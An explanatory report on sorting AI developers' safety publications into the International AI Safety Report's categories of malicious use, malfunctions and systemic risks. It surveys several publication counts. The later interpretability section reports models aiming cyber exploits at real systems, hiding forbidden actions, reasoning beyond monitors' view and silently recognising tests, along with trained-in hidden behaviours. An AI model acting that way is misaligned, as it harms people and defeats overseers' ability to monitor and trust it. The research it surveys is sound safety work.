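# Sorting AI developers' safety work by the International AI Safety Report's categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

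## What are the Report's three risk categories, and how have their contents changed?

The *International AI Safety Report* (the Report) is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the chatbots that write prose and computer code. The Report excludes narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones. Since its first version in 2024, the Report has sorted risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This scheme is a natural candidate for counting how much safety work AI developers do on each kind of risk, because it is short and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated experts to advise on the Report. No one appears to have published such a count.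 Whether the categories would suit one depends first on what they contain, which changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026.

### Who writes the Report, and what it leaves out

The governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in the United Kingdom, in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), presented the work of 75 experts in time for the May 2024 summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100.

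Independent writers have full discretion over the text. The nominated experts give technical feedback on drafts, which companies and civil society groups also review. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so several developers whose work a count would cover had the chance to comment on the risk categories. The Report is intended for policymakers and presents evidence without recommending policies.

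The Report has been limited to general-purpose AI since the interim edition. Bengio explained there that the time for writing was short, and that this kind of AI had advanced fastest while researchers understood its risks least. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also limit the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They do so because uncertainty is high at the frontier, which makes careful analysis most useful there, and because the United Nations now has its own scientific panel on AI, which can take up the broader concerns. The scope is narrower than in 2025, when the Report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

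The "emerging" risks the Report still covers include well-documented harms such as voice-cloning scams and fake intimate images. Some of the topics it dropped also have firm evidence behind them. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio counted biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established, and added that no combination of techniques could fully resolve them. A topic may therefore leave the Report because of an agreement about which scientific body covers what, and its removal doesn't show that developers have solved the problem or stopped working on it.

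### The three categories and the two senses of "systemic risk"

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are cases in which an AI system fails, or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, although its user intended no harm. Bengio and colleagues write that systemic risks come from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy".

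According to a footnote to that last definition, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean risks from general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". For example, the risk that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen is a malicious use risk in the Report, because the harm needs a person who intends it. In the EU's sense it is a systemic risk, because the harm could be very large. A developer that writes for European regulators may therefore put "systemic risk" in the title of a document about biological weapons, and anyone who collects papers by searching for the phrase will put that document in the wrong group.

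The Report classifies malicious use by what the user intended, malfunctions by whether the system behaved as it should, and systemic risks by how widely people have adopted the technology. A single harm can fit more than one category, and Bengio and colleagues state that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

Some risks fit more than one category. The Report discusses emotional dependence on chatbots under manipulation, which belongs to malicious use, and again under human autonomy, which belongs to systemic risks. The January 2025 edition listed privacy under systemic risks, but the entry covered both accidental leaks of personal data from a model and the deliberate use of AI to infer sensitive facts about someone. Such overlaps matter little in a review of risks, where writers can add cross-references, but anyone counting papers must either count a paper twice or choose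 one category for it.

### What a tally needs

Here, a tally is a count of safety staff or publications sorted into categories by a written rule. Whoever makes one first chooses the unit, which may be a paper, a job, or a full-time equivalent (one person's full working time, a unit that lets part-time work be added up). They then choose the categories and, last, a coding rule, which tells the coder (the person or model that assigns each item) where an item goes, including items that fit two categories or none.

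The Report supplies only the categories from that list. The categories overlap, so a sorting rule would have to specify whether a paper on emotional dependence, for example, counts once, counts twice or is split in half. They are also not exhaustive, so the rule would need a group for papers that fit none of them. Neither question had to be settled for the Report's purpose, which was to explain how different harms come about.

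The Report's chapters on managing risk also support this reading. Every edition has one, organised mostly by technique. In the interim edition it ran from training more trustworthy models to monitoring and intervention, with sections on fairness and on privacy that matched two of the risk headings. The January 2025 edition kept a section on privacy methods but had none on fairness. In the 2026 edition, none of the chapter's headings corresponds to a single risk. They are challenges, risk management practices, technical safeguards and monitoring, open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and societal resilience.

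Some safety techniques reduce risks in more than one category, so they have no natural place in a list of risks. Adversarial training, for example, exposes a model during training to inputs designed to make it fail. In 2025 Bengio discussed it mainly as a defence against people who attack a model's safeguards, while Bengio and colleagues list it among the ways to make a system reliable. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, applies even more widely. Bengio expected it to help with malfunctions ranging from bias to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Such cross-category work makes up a large part of what safety researchers do day to day.

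### The headings in three editions

The next table compares the risk chapter's headings in the interim edition and the two full editions. Each row covers one topic, as far as the titles allow.

| Category | Interim edition, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
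| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
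| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No heading |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No heading |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No heading |
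| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | No heading |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | No heading |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | No heading |
| Systemic risks | No heading | No heading | Human autonomy |
| Outside the three | Cross-cutting risk factors | Impact of open-weight models on AI risks | No heading |

The names of the three categories have not changed. The interim and January 2025 editions listed the same thirteen topics under them, with some retitled. The 2026 edition dropped six of these and added one, human autonomy, leaving eight. Malicious use kept all four of its topics, malfunctions went from three to two, and systemic risks went from six to two, or from almost half of the topics to a quarter.

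Some headings stayed in place while their contents changed. The interim edition's "dual use science risks" covered only biology, and Bengio noted that there was too little scientific work to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. A developer's paper on keeping a model from explaining nerve agents therefore had no proper heading until 2025. In the interim edition, manipulation meant disinformation and its effect on politics. By 2026 it also covered private exchanges with sales agents on company websites and with companion apps, which are AI products that people use for emotionally engaging conversation.

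The row that begins with "product functionality issues" changed most. That heading concerned confusion about what a product can do, with causes such as misleading advertising and poor guidance to users. The 2026 edition defines reliability as the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends, and its examples are technical failures: made-up information, basic reasoning errors, mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, misuse of software tools, and breakdowns between several AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision). A study of exaggerated claims in chatbot advertisements would have been a central case in 2024, but a coder using the 2026 definition would hesitate to include it.

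The bottom row of the table matters more to a count of work than to a review of risks. Bengio distinguished a risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity, from a cross-cutting risk factor, a condition that contributes to several risks at once. The interim edition had eleven such factors. Seven were technical:

- general-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to test them all;
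- developers understand little of how their models work inside;
- systems can act on goals that nobody intended;
- a fault can reach millions of users quickly;
- methods of evaluation are immature;
- developers cannot prevent even overtly harmful behaviour in every circumstance;
- some developers are building systems that act with more autonomy.

The four societal factors were weak incentives for competing developers to invest in safety, regulation that lags behind the technology, a lack of transparency that makes it hard to determine who is liable, and the difficulty of tracking how people train, deploy and use models. Much of safety teams' work aims to reduce the technical factors, above all the poor understanding of models and immature evaluations.

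The later editions have no heading for this material in the risk chapter. Much of it reappears in the chapter on risk management, as general challenges in 2025 and as "technical and institutional challenges" in 2026. The move is harmless for readers of the Report, but anyone sorting papers by its risk scheme loses the one place where an interpretability paper would clearly have fitted.

Two shorter Key Updates came out between the two full editions because, as Bengio's foreword to the first explains, the field moves too quickly for one publication a year. The first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), was released in October 2025. It covers biological risk, cyber offence and defence, AI companions, labour markets, and the monitoring and control of AI systems, without the three category headings. Its topics were chosen because significant new evidence had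 appeared on them, so the missing headings are not evidence that the scheme had been abandoned. Its separate section on companion apps does anticipate the next edition, which made human autonomy a heading four months later. The November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), subtitled *Technical Safeguards and Risk Management*, reviews risk management practices, a subject for which the full editions do not use the three categories either. The categories returned, with their new contents, in February 2026.

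### Where the dropped topics went

Most of the topics that lost their headings still appear in the 2026 edition under other headings. Bias, once a malfunction in its own right, now appears under another malfunction, reliability. That section's table of documented failures includes inaccurate and biased medical information as an example of hallucination, the term for fabricated or false output. Privacy has moved from systemic risks to malfunctions. The same table's examples of failures in using tools include a privacy breach in which an AI agent sent a user's private image to a third-party service.

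The Report's discussion of energy moved from the chapter on risks in 2025 to the chapter on capabilities in 2026. The 2025 Report treated computing infrastructure's use of energy, water and raw materials as an environmental harm. The 2026 Report covers whether electricity supply will hold back progress. It estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes, and concludes that supply is unlikely to stop the growth of computing power before the end of the decade.

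Two other topics, market concentration and the global divide, appear less clearly in the 2026 edition. The 2025 concern about market concentration was partly that one bug in a widely used system could disrupt banks and hospitals at the same time. The 2026 edition makes a related point under reliability, that AI agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way. The global divide appears in the section on labour markets, in an estimate that AI's effect on economic growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. No heading in the new risk chapter covers copyright.

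These traces can help a coder justify a category, but they don't provide a rule for choosing one. An example in a table supports treating an accidental leak by an AI agent as a malfunction. It helps much less with a paper on removing names from training data before training begins, because nothing has failed yet. Two careful coders using the same edition could classify that paper differently.

### Five papers under two editions

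Five invented papers, each of a type a developer might publish, illustrate the effect on a count. The first tests whether a model rates identical job applications differently when the applicant's gender changes. The second presents a method that stops a model from repeating personal details in its training data. The third measures the electricity a chatbot uses per question. The fourth compares the tasks people bring to a chatbot with the tasks that make up various occupations. (In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reproduce a real comparison of this type, for Anthropic's model Claude and the US workforce.) The fifth examines whether heavy users of a chatbot come to rely on it emotionally.

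The table codes them three times, using the January 2025 headings, the February 2026 headings, and the 2026 edition again with a lenient rule that also includes anything resembling one of that edition's listed examples of failure.

| Paper | January 2025 | February 2026, headings only | February 2026, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in rating job applications | Malfunctions | None | Malfunctions |
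| Preventing leaks of personal data | Systemic risks | None | Malfunctions |
| Electricity per question | Systemic risks | None | None |
| Chatbot use by occupation | Systemic risks | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| Emotional reliance | None | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |

Only the paper on occupations stays in the same category under every rule. The paper on emotional reliance doesn't clearly fit any category in the 2025 edition. Bengio briefly mentions the subject there under manipulation of public opinion, citing research on AI agents that could exploit a user's emotional dependence to influence beliefs. The invented study involves no such manipulator, so malicious use is a poor fit. The 2026 edition covers the subject under human autonomy, although a coder who started with the section on manipulation would find it there first.

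The effect is larger in a count over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer publishes 20 safety papers in 2025 and the same mix in 2026: six on bias, five on loss of control, four on privacy, two on jobs, two on emotional reliance and one on energy. Suppose too that the person counting uses the newest edition each year.

| Category | 2025 papers, January 2025 headings | 2026 papers, February 2026 headings | 2026 papers, lenient rule |
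|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malfunctions | 11 | 5 | 15 |
| Systemic risks | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| No category | 2 | 11 | 1 |

The developer did the same work both times, but work on malfunctions appears to fall by more than half or rise by more than a third, depending on the coder's rule. Work on systemic risks appears to drop from seven papers to four under either rule. Because real output also varies from year to year, a reader of the finished count could not tell a change in the research from a change in the categories.

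Using one named edition to code every year's papers, including those published before it, removes the false trend but leaves some papers out. The 2025 headings exclude the papers on emotional reliance. The 2026 headings, strictly applied, exclude those on bias, privacy and energy, and more than half of the invented developer's output fits no category. Waiting for the headings to settle is not a good alternative, since Bengio wrote in 2025 that the scope of future editions was undecided, and the next edition did change.

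Someone could also combine the two lists. The thirteen 2025 headings plus human autonomy make fourteen, which gives each of the five invented papers a place. But the combined list belongs to no edition, so it lacks the authority of a document that experts from some 30 countries have advised on. It also brings back the disagreement over privacy, which has a heading under systemic risks in 2025 but appears as an example under malfunctions in 2026. The person counting would have to choose between them, and in the invented case that choice changes the category of four of the 20 papers.

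## How have developers' safety publications been counted so far?

Several researchers have counted developers' safety publications, but none used the Report's categories. They sorted papers by technique, by topic, or into safety and everything else, and they disagreed about what counts as safety work. These choices limit how much of each result applies to malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

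### Technical papers at three companies, 2022 to 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined the term as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They wanted to identify the research that companies would do anyway, so that governments and philanthropists could avoid funding the same work.

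The researchers identified eleven approaches to AI safety by reviewing existing research agendas and talking to experts. They then searched the companies' websites, and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in their titles. They included a paper if a company's website hosted or linked to it, or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They read each title and abstract, chose the single approach that fitted best, then checked their choices with a language model and changed some of them. Their list of papers is public, so other people can recode it. They do not report inter-coder agreement, which is how often independent coders choose the same category, corrected for chance.

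Two versions of the results are in circulation. The web summary, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports 61 papers across eight approaches and none in three others. It omits some papers because of a fault in the search code. The corrected version of 25 September 2024 reports 80 papers across nine approaches and none in the other two. The table uses the corrected figures.

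| Approach | What the research does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Improves how people's judgements shape a model in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translates a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improves a system's worst behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Tests whether a system has dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
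| Power-seeking tendencies | Studies and reduces a system's pursuit of power or resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Makes systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Looks for alternatives to current methods that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removes dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Builds simple models with a bad trait on purpose, in order to study it | 1 | 1% |
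| Multi-agent safety | Addresses risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limits the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The top four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. One inconsistency remains in the corrected text, which credits Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although the table gives a total of 19.

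A developer with a count of zero may still have published on the topic. Delaney and colleagues point out that DeepMind had published on cooperation between AI agents, including a set of test scenarios called Melting Pot. Those papers fell outside the sample because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website did not link to them, or their titles lacked the search terms. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, but the team did not describe its work as safety.

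The study also excludes fixes to systems already in use, technical tools for governance, and work on the settings in which AI operates, such as using AI to strengthen a society's cyber defences. It leaves out research on unlearning for privacy and tests for stereotypes and hate speech because leaks of personal data, stereotypes and hate speech are less relevant to large-scale risks.

### What the companies stood to gain

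A count of publications misses the safety research that companies don't publish. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold research that also makes models more capable, and publishing some research would help attackers. Other work goes unpublished because writing a paper takes time. To allow for this, Delaney and colleagues considered how each research approach could improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its products more useful. They left out the values of staff and leaders because it is unclear how these affect the choice between research areas.

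Human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, does well on all three because it makes the chatbot much more helpful and less likely to embarrass its developer or break a law on hate speech. The researchers expected less interest in more speculative versions of this approach, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, because any benefit is years away. Interpretability impresses potential recruits more than customers, and companies may also worry that progress on it will lead to earlier rules requiring explanations of AI decisions.

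The researchers suspected unpublished work most strongly in robustness, because publishing a defence can help the people it is meant to stop. They also saw a conflict of interest in safety evaluations. Governments increasingly ask for these tests, which gives companies a good reason to develop their own, but also a reason to make them easy to pass.

They expected three approaches to stay neglected without outside money. A model organism of misalignment may alarm the public, and it can create legal exposure because a company that has demonstrated a flaw will find it hard to deny knowing about it. Failures between several companies' agents are hard to blame on any one company, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. Safety by design produces benefits late, if at all. They predicted modest growth for control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

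These are reasoned guesses, and the work on model organisms shows their limits. Anthropic's researchers pioneered that approach despite incentives against it, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that the company might continue it.

### Company papers beside university papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that research that stops at a model's release provides little information about what happens when millions of people use it. The study comes from the Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project, which argues for more corporate transparency. It selected 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

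Most of the sample came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It holds no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites and added Delaney and colleagues' data. The two studies are therefore not independent. The researchers did not search Meta's website, so the company total is probably too low.

A keyword search first kept papers that mentioned terms such as "safety", "bias", "control" or "evaluation", which roughly halved the sample. An OpenAI language model then rejected about two-thirds of those papers and assigned each remaining paper to one of eight topics based on its title and abstract. The study gives the model as o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini in different places, and it does not describe any check of the model's choices against human coders.

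Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half a paper. Counted this way, the companies produced 255 safety papers out of 1,527 on generative AI, about one in six, and the universities produced 438 out of 3,578, about one in eight. The row labelled "All Generative AI" in the study's tables leaves out the safety papers, so the totals given here add the two rows. Dividing by that row alone would raise the companies' safety share from 17% to 20%.

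Strauss and colleagues show the split by topic only in charts, without printed totals. Testing and evaluation is the largest topic among company papers, followed by alignment, privacy and security, interpretability and transparency, and ethics and bias. The smallest topics are deployment risks and model traits, policy and governance, and, in last place, the safety of AI agents. They also report that company work on alignment and on testing accelerated notably between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025.

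The study's summary says that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias, which is a stronger claim than the rest of the study supports. The detailed findings say that the subject is far more prominent in academic research than in company research, measured by citations. The chart of company papers still ranks it fifth of eight topics by number of papers and third by citations. The evidence does support a change of emphasis, because when alignment and testing grow quickly, work on bias loses share even if the number of papers on it holds steady. The researchers also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be settled before release, and less as a measurable disparity in how a product treats people. A coder who reads only abstracts could easily file a paper that treats bias as part of a model's personality under alignment.

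Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search over all the generative AI papers to find those on harms that appear after release. The table gives authorship-adjusted counts, and its last column gives the share of matching papers that also counted as safety research.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Also safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 24 | 28 | 55% |
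| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation, including phishing and spam | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

The search found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities'). Universities published a little over twice as many papers as companies overall, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. Companies did not lag in this way on accuracy, perhaps because a chatbot that invents facts is also a worse product. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots, and only four papers in the whole database addressed moderation and filtering.

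The last column shows that these numbers do not measure safety work. The search for medicine matches a paper that uses a language model to summarise hospital notes whether or not the paper concerns any risk, and only about a quarter of the medical papers counted as safety research. The behaviour search could also miss relevant papers, because it included words such as "addictive" and "persuasive" but none that would find a study of loneliness or attachment.

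Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritizes existential risk. The counts are not enough to test that explanation. Companies moderate and monitor every day, so the four papers on moderation mainly show how little of this work they publish. The researchers also note that Google DeepMind's publications on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may be holding back research to protect its competitive position.

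### Counts from titles and keywords

It takes much less work to have a language model read only the titles. One informal analysis posted online used this method on 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index, which began in 2023. Google's Gemini 3 Flash estimated how likely each title was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst rounded the safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a smoothed trend for each company. OpenAI's safety share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell clearly. The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the evidence for ranking them is weak.

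The choice of sources explains part of the result. The analysis used Anthropic's main research page, but the company publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog. These include work on model organisms, an approach for which Delaney and colleagues found one paper. DeepMind's index includes much science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share, and an indexed paper takes a different amount of effort from a post on a company's front page. None of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Safety's share of publications can therefore differ greatly from its share of research effort, and can fall simply because a company has started to write more about its products.

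Counting words has a similar weakness. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traced nine keywords through 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications. "Safety" and "risk" dominated both collections, and "ethics" was marginal throughout. In the publications, "policy" peaked between 2017 and 2019, and "alignment" became a focus only later. The web articles tended to group many different concerns under the label "AI safety". Searching OpenAI's website for "safety" would therefore return too many articles, and a fixed list of search terms would find more in some years than in others as the company's vocabulary changed.

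The largest sample, in *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten major academic conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study measures the shares that focus on safety, on ethics and on race, by year and by venue. It also examines whether abstracts mention harm to people, and whether they describe it in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. Because it counts conference papers by anyone, it describes the field rather than the developers. It would not include a developer's blog posts or system cards (the documents that companies release with a new model). Vocabulary matters for any tally, though, since a paper on discriminatory outputs can be counted as safety or ethics depending on the words its authors use.

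### Grades in place of counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. This edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and graded the company in each domain.

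"Technical AI Safety Research" is one of the 37 indicators. It belongs to the existential safety domain, which also covers a company's strategy for that risk, its internal monitoring and control, and its support for outside safety research. In that domain Anthropic and OpenAI received D+, Google DeepMind received D, and the other six companies failed. Readers can't infer a company's research from its grade, because the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and the index publishes the average of their grades but keeps the individual grades confidential. A company with many safety papers and no credible strategy could get the same grade as one with few papers and a credible strategy.

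The institute also sent the companies a survey of 34 questions. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, and three about the internal use of models. The other nine cover safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied; xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. Even complete answers about teams would therefore cover only five of the nine companies, and the staff would still have to be divided between kinds of risk.

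### Converting the results to the three categories

The study by Delaney and colleagues is the easiest to convert to the report's categories, because it gives exact paper counts for each approach. Power-seeking, honest AI, safety by design and model organisms mostly concern unintended behavior by AI systems, so their nine papers can count under malfunctions. Unlearning, as the study uses the term, keeps dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it, so its two papers can count under malicious use.

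The remaining 69 papers belong to the four largest approaches, each of which serves more than one category. Human feedback teaches a model both to refuse a criminal's request and to do what an honest user meant. Robustness covers both deliberate attacks and ordinary but unfamiliar inputs. An evaluation may test whether a model helps with biological weapons or whether it tends to escape oversight. The table gives the range that results if a coder could assign these 69 papers to either malicious use or malfunctions.

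| Category | Papers that fit by approach | Largest possible number |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 2 | 71 |
| Malfunctions | 9 | 78 |
| Systemic risks | 0 | 0 |

Malfunctions could thus account for between 11% and 98% of the papers. Narrowing the range would mean going back to the individual papers and applying a rule for those that fit several categories. The figure for systemic risks is zero because the study excluded such work from the start.

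The topics that Strauss and colleagues used fit the International AI Safety Report's categories only a little better. Without printed totals for each topic, sorting them would show which category each topic belongs to, but not how many publications fall into each category.

| Topic | Where the Report's scheme would put it |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | No single category |
| Alignment | Mostly malfunctions |
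| Privacy and security | Malicious use for attacks; accidental leaks have no heading in the 2026 edition |
| Interpretability and transparency | No single category |
| Ethics and bias | Malfunctions in the 2025 edition; no heading in 2026 |
| Deployment risks and model traits | All three |
| Policy and governance | No single category |
| Safety of AI agents | Mostly malfunctions |

The topic of deployment risks and model traits is the hardest to sort into the Report's categories. Its definition includes addictive products, which the Report would treat as a systemic risk; phishing and ransomware, which are malicious use; and models that flatter their users, which is closer to a malfunction. Most of the evidence on human autonomy would also fall under this topic.

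Two rows of the keyword search fit the International AI Safety Report's categories fairly directly. The 24 company papers on accuracy match reliability, and most of the eight on misinformation would match malicious use. Medicine, finance and advertising are settings where any of the three kinds of harm can occur. No topic or search term in the study corresponds to the labour market, although the search for "hiring" would find a paper on hiring tools.

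Converting the title-based analysis to the International AI Safety Report's categories would require running the model again with different instructions. This is possible because the titles are public, but a title such as "Strengthening Red Teams", from the Anthropic blog that the analysis missed, does not reveal which risk the work was meant to address. The index cannot be converted, because a grade cannot be divided among the categories.

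Each conversion also loses the most useful part of the original. Delaney and colleagues could tell a funder that the companies' papers included almost nothing on multi-agent safety. Conversion hides that gap by counting multi-agent safety under malfunctions, a category that would seem to have plenty of papers.

### The Report's starred references

The Report's 2026 reference list provides some data on company research by marking "industry-affiliated references" with an asterisk. These are works published by a for-profit AI company, or with more than half of their authors affiliated with one. The asterisk also covers companies other than the leading developers, including Cohere, LG, Nvidia and ByteDance.

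Counting each reference once per section gives these shares for three of the Report's sections on malicious use.

| Section | References | Starred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Influence and manipulation | 109 | 17 | 16% |
| Cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |

All three belong to malicious use, so the figures cannot show how that category ranks against malfunctions or systemic risks. That comparison would need the same count for biological and chemical risks and for the four sections in the other two categories.

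Even within malicious use, the shares measure what the Report cites, not what companies publish. The share for cyberattacks is high because companies can see attackers using their products and networks, and they report on it. In the section's table of threat trends, 11 of the 14 sources quoted carry a star. Company reports of attacks describe what attackers did, and many contain no safety research. Other starred works are system cards, which Strauss and colleagues excluded from their count. For fake content, the Report relies heavily on surveys, incident databases and academic studies of victims. A developer could publish dozens of papers on detecting cloned voices without changing the 7% share, unless the Report's writers chose to cite them.

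## Can a safety paper be assigned to one of the three categories?

Some papers are easy to assign. For example, a paper on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent belongs under malicious use. Papers about methods are harder to assign, because the Report classifies harms by their cause and many methods work against several causes. Most of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted are about methods.

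In their chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards by when people apply them: while building a model, while running it, or afterwards, when investigators try to trace models and AI-generated content in the wider world. One safeguard is the content filter, which screens a model's inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues credit it with reducing both accidental harm and misuse, so a paper on a better filter would have a clear place in their list of safeguards but would fit under both malfunctions and malicious use.

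Interpretability, prompt injection and persuasion show different versions of the problem.

### Interpretability: one method, several harms

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

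Part of the reason is that people who monitor a model mostly read its answers and written reasoning, but models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also investigates incidents. Claude and other models have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey expects interpretability to help explain why.

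These aims fit malfunctions, because they concern behaviour that developers did not want. A coder who goes by topic alone could still misclassify studies of the incidents. A study of why a model attacked a real computer system looks like a paper on cyberattacks, which the Report places under malicious use. But if nobody told the model to attack, the harm is a malfunction.

Other interpretability work has broader uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to turn another model's internal activity into text, and a further model to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which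 the model believed that it was being tested and did not mention it, which makes this research on malfunctions. The same method also revealed facts about users, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. It could therefore be used to study privacy, which the January 2025 edition classed as a systemic risk.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) covers two of the categories. It tests whether individual neurons, the small processing units of a network, are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. In a further test, most methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity appeared to hide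 the knowledge instead of removing it. The hidden behaviours are malfunctions, and the hazardous knowledge falls under malicious use because the main concern is that someone might misuse it.

The connection to systemic risks is weaker. A research digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, includes a study of an "Assistant Axis", a pattern inside language models that drifts during emotionally charged conversations. The drift is associated with more harmful responses. This could help researchers studying emotional dependence on chatbots, but the study examines the model and doesn't measure any effect on society. The same digest covers work that combines classifiers with probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The combination catches misuse with fewer errors and costs much less to run.

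Anthropic's change of priorities could distort a tally. A paper from the older programme may describe how a network represents a concept and mention no harm, while one from the newer programme is more likely to open with misalignment. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. If coders rely on the harm that researchers mention, the tally of papers on malfunctions will rise partly because researchers now explain their work differently.

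### Prompt injection: a failure that someone causes on purpose

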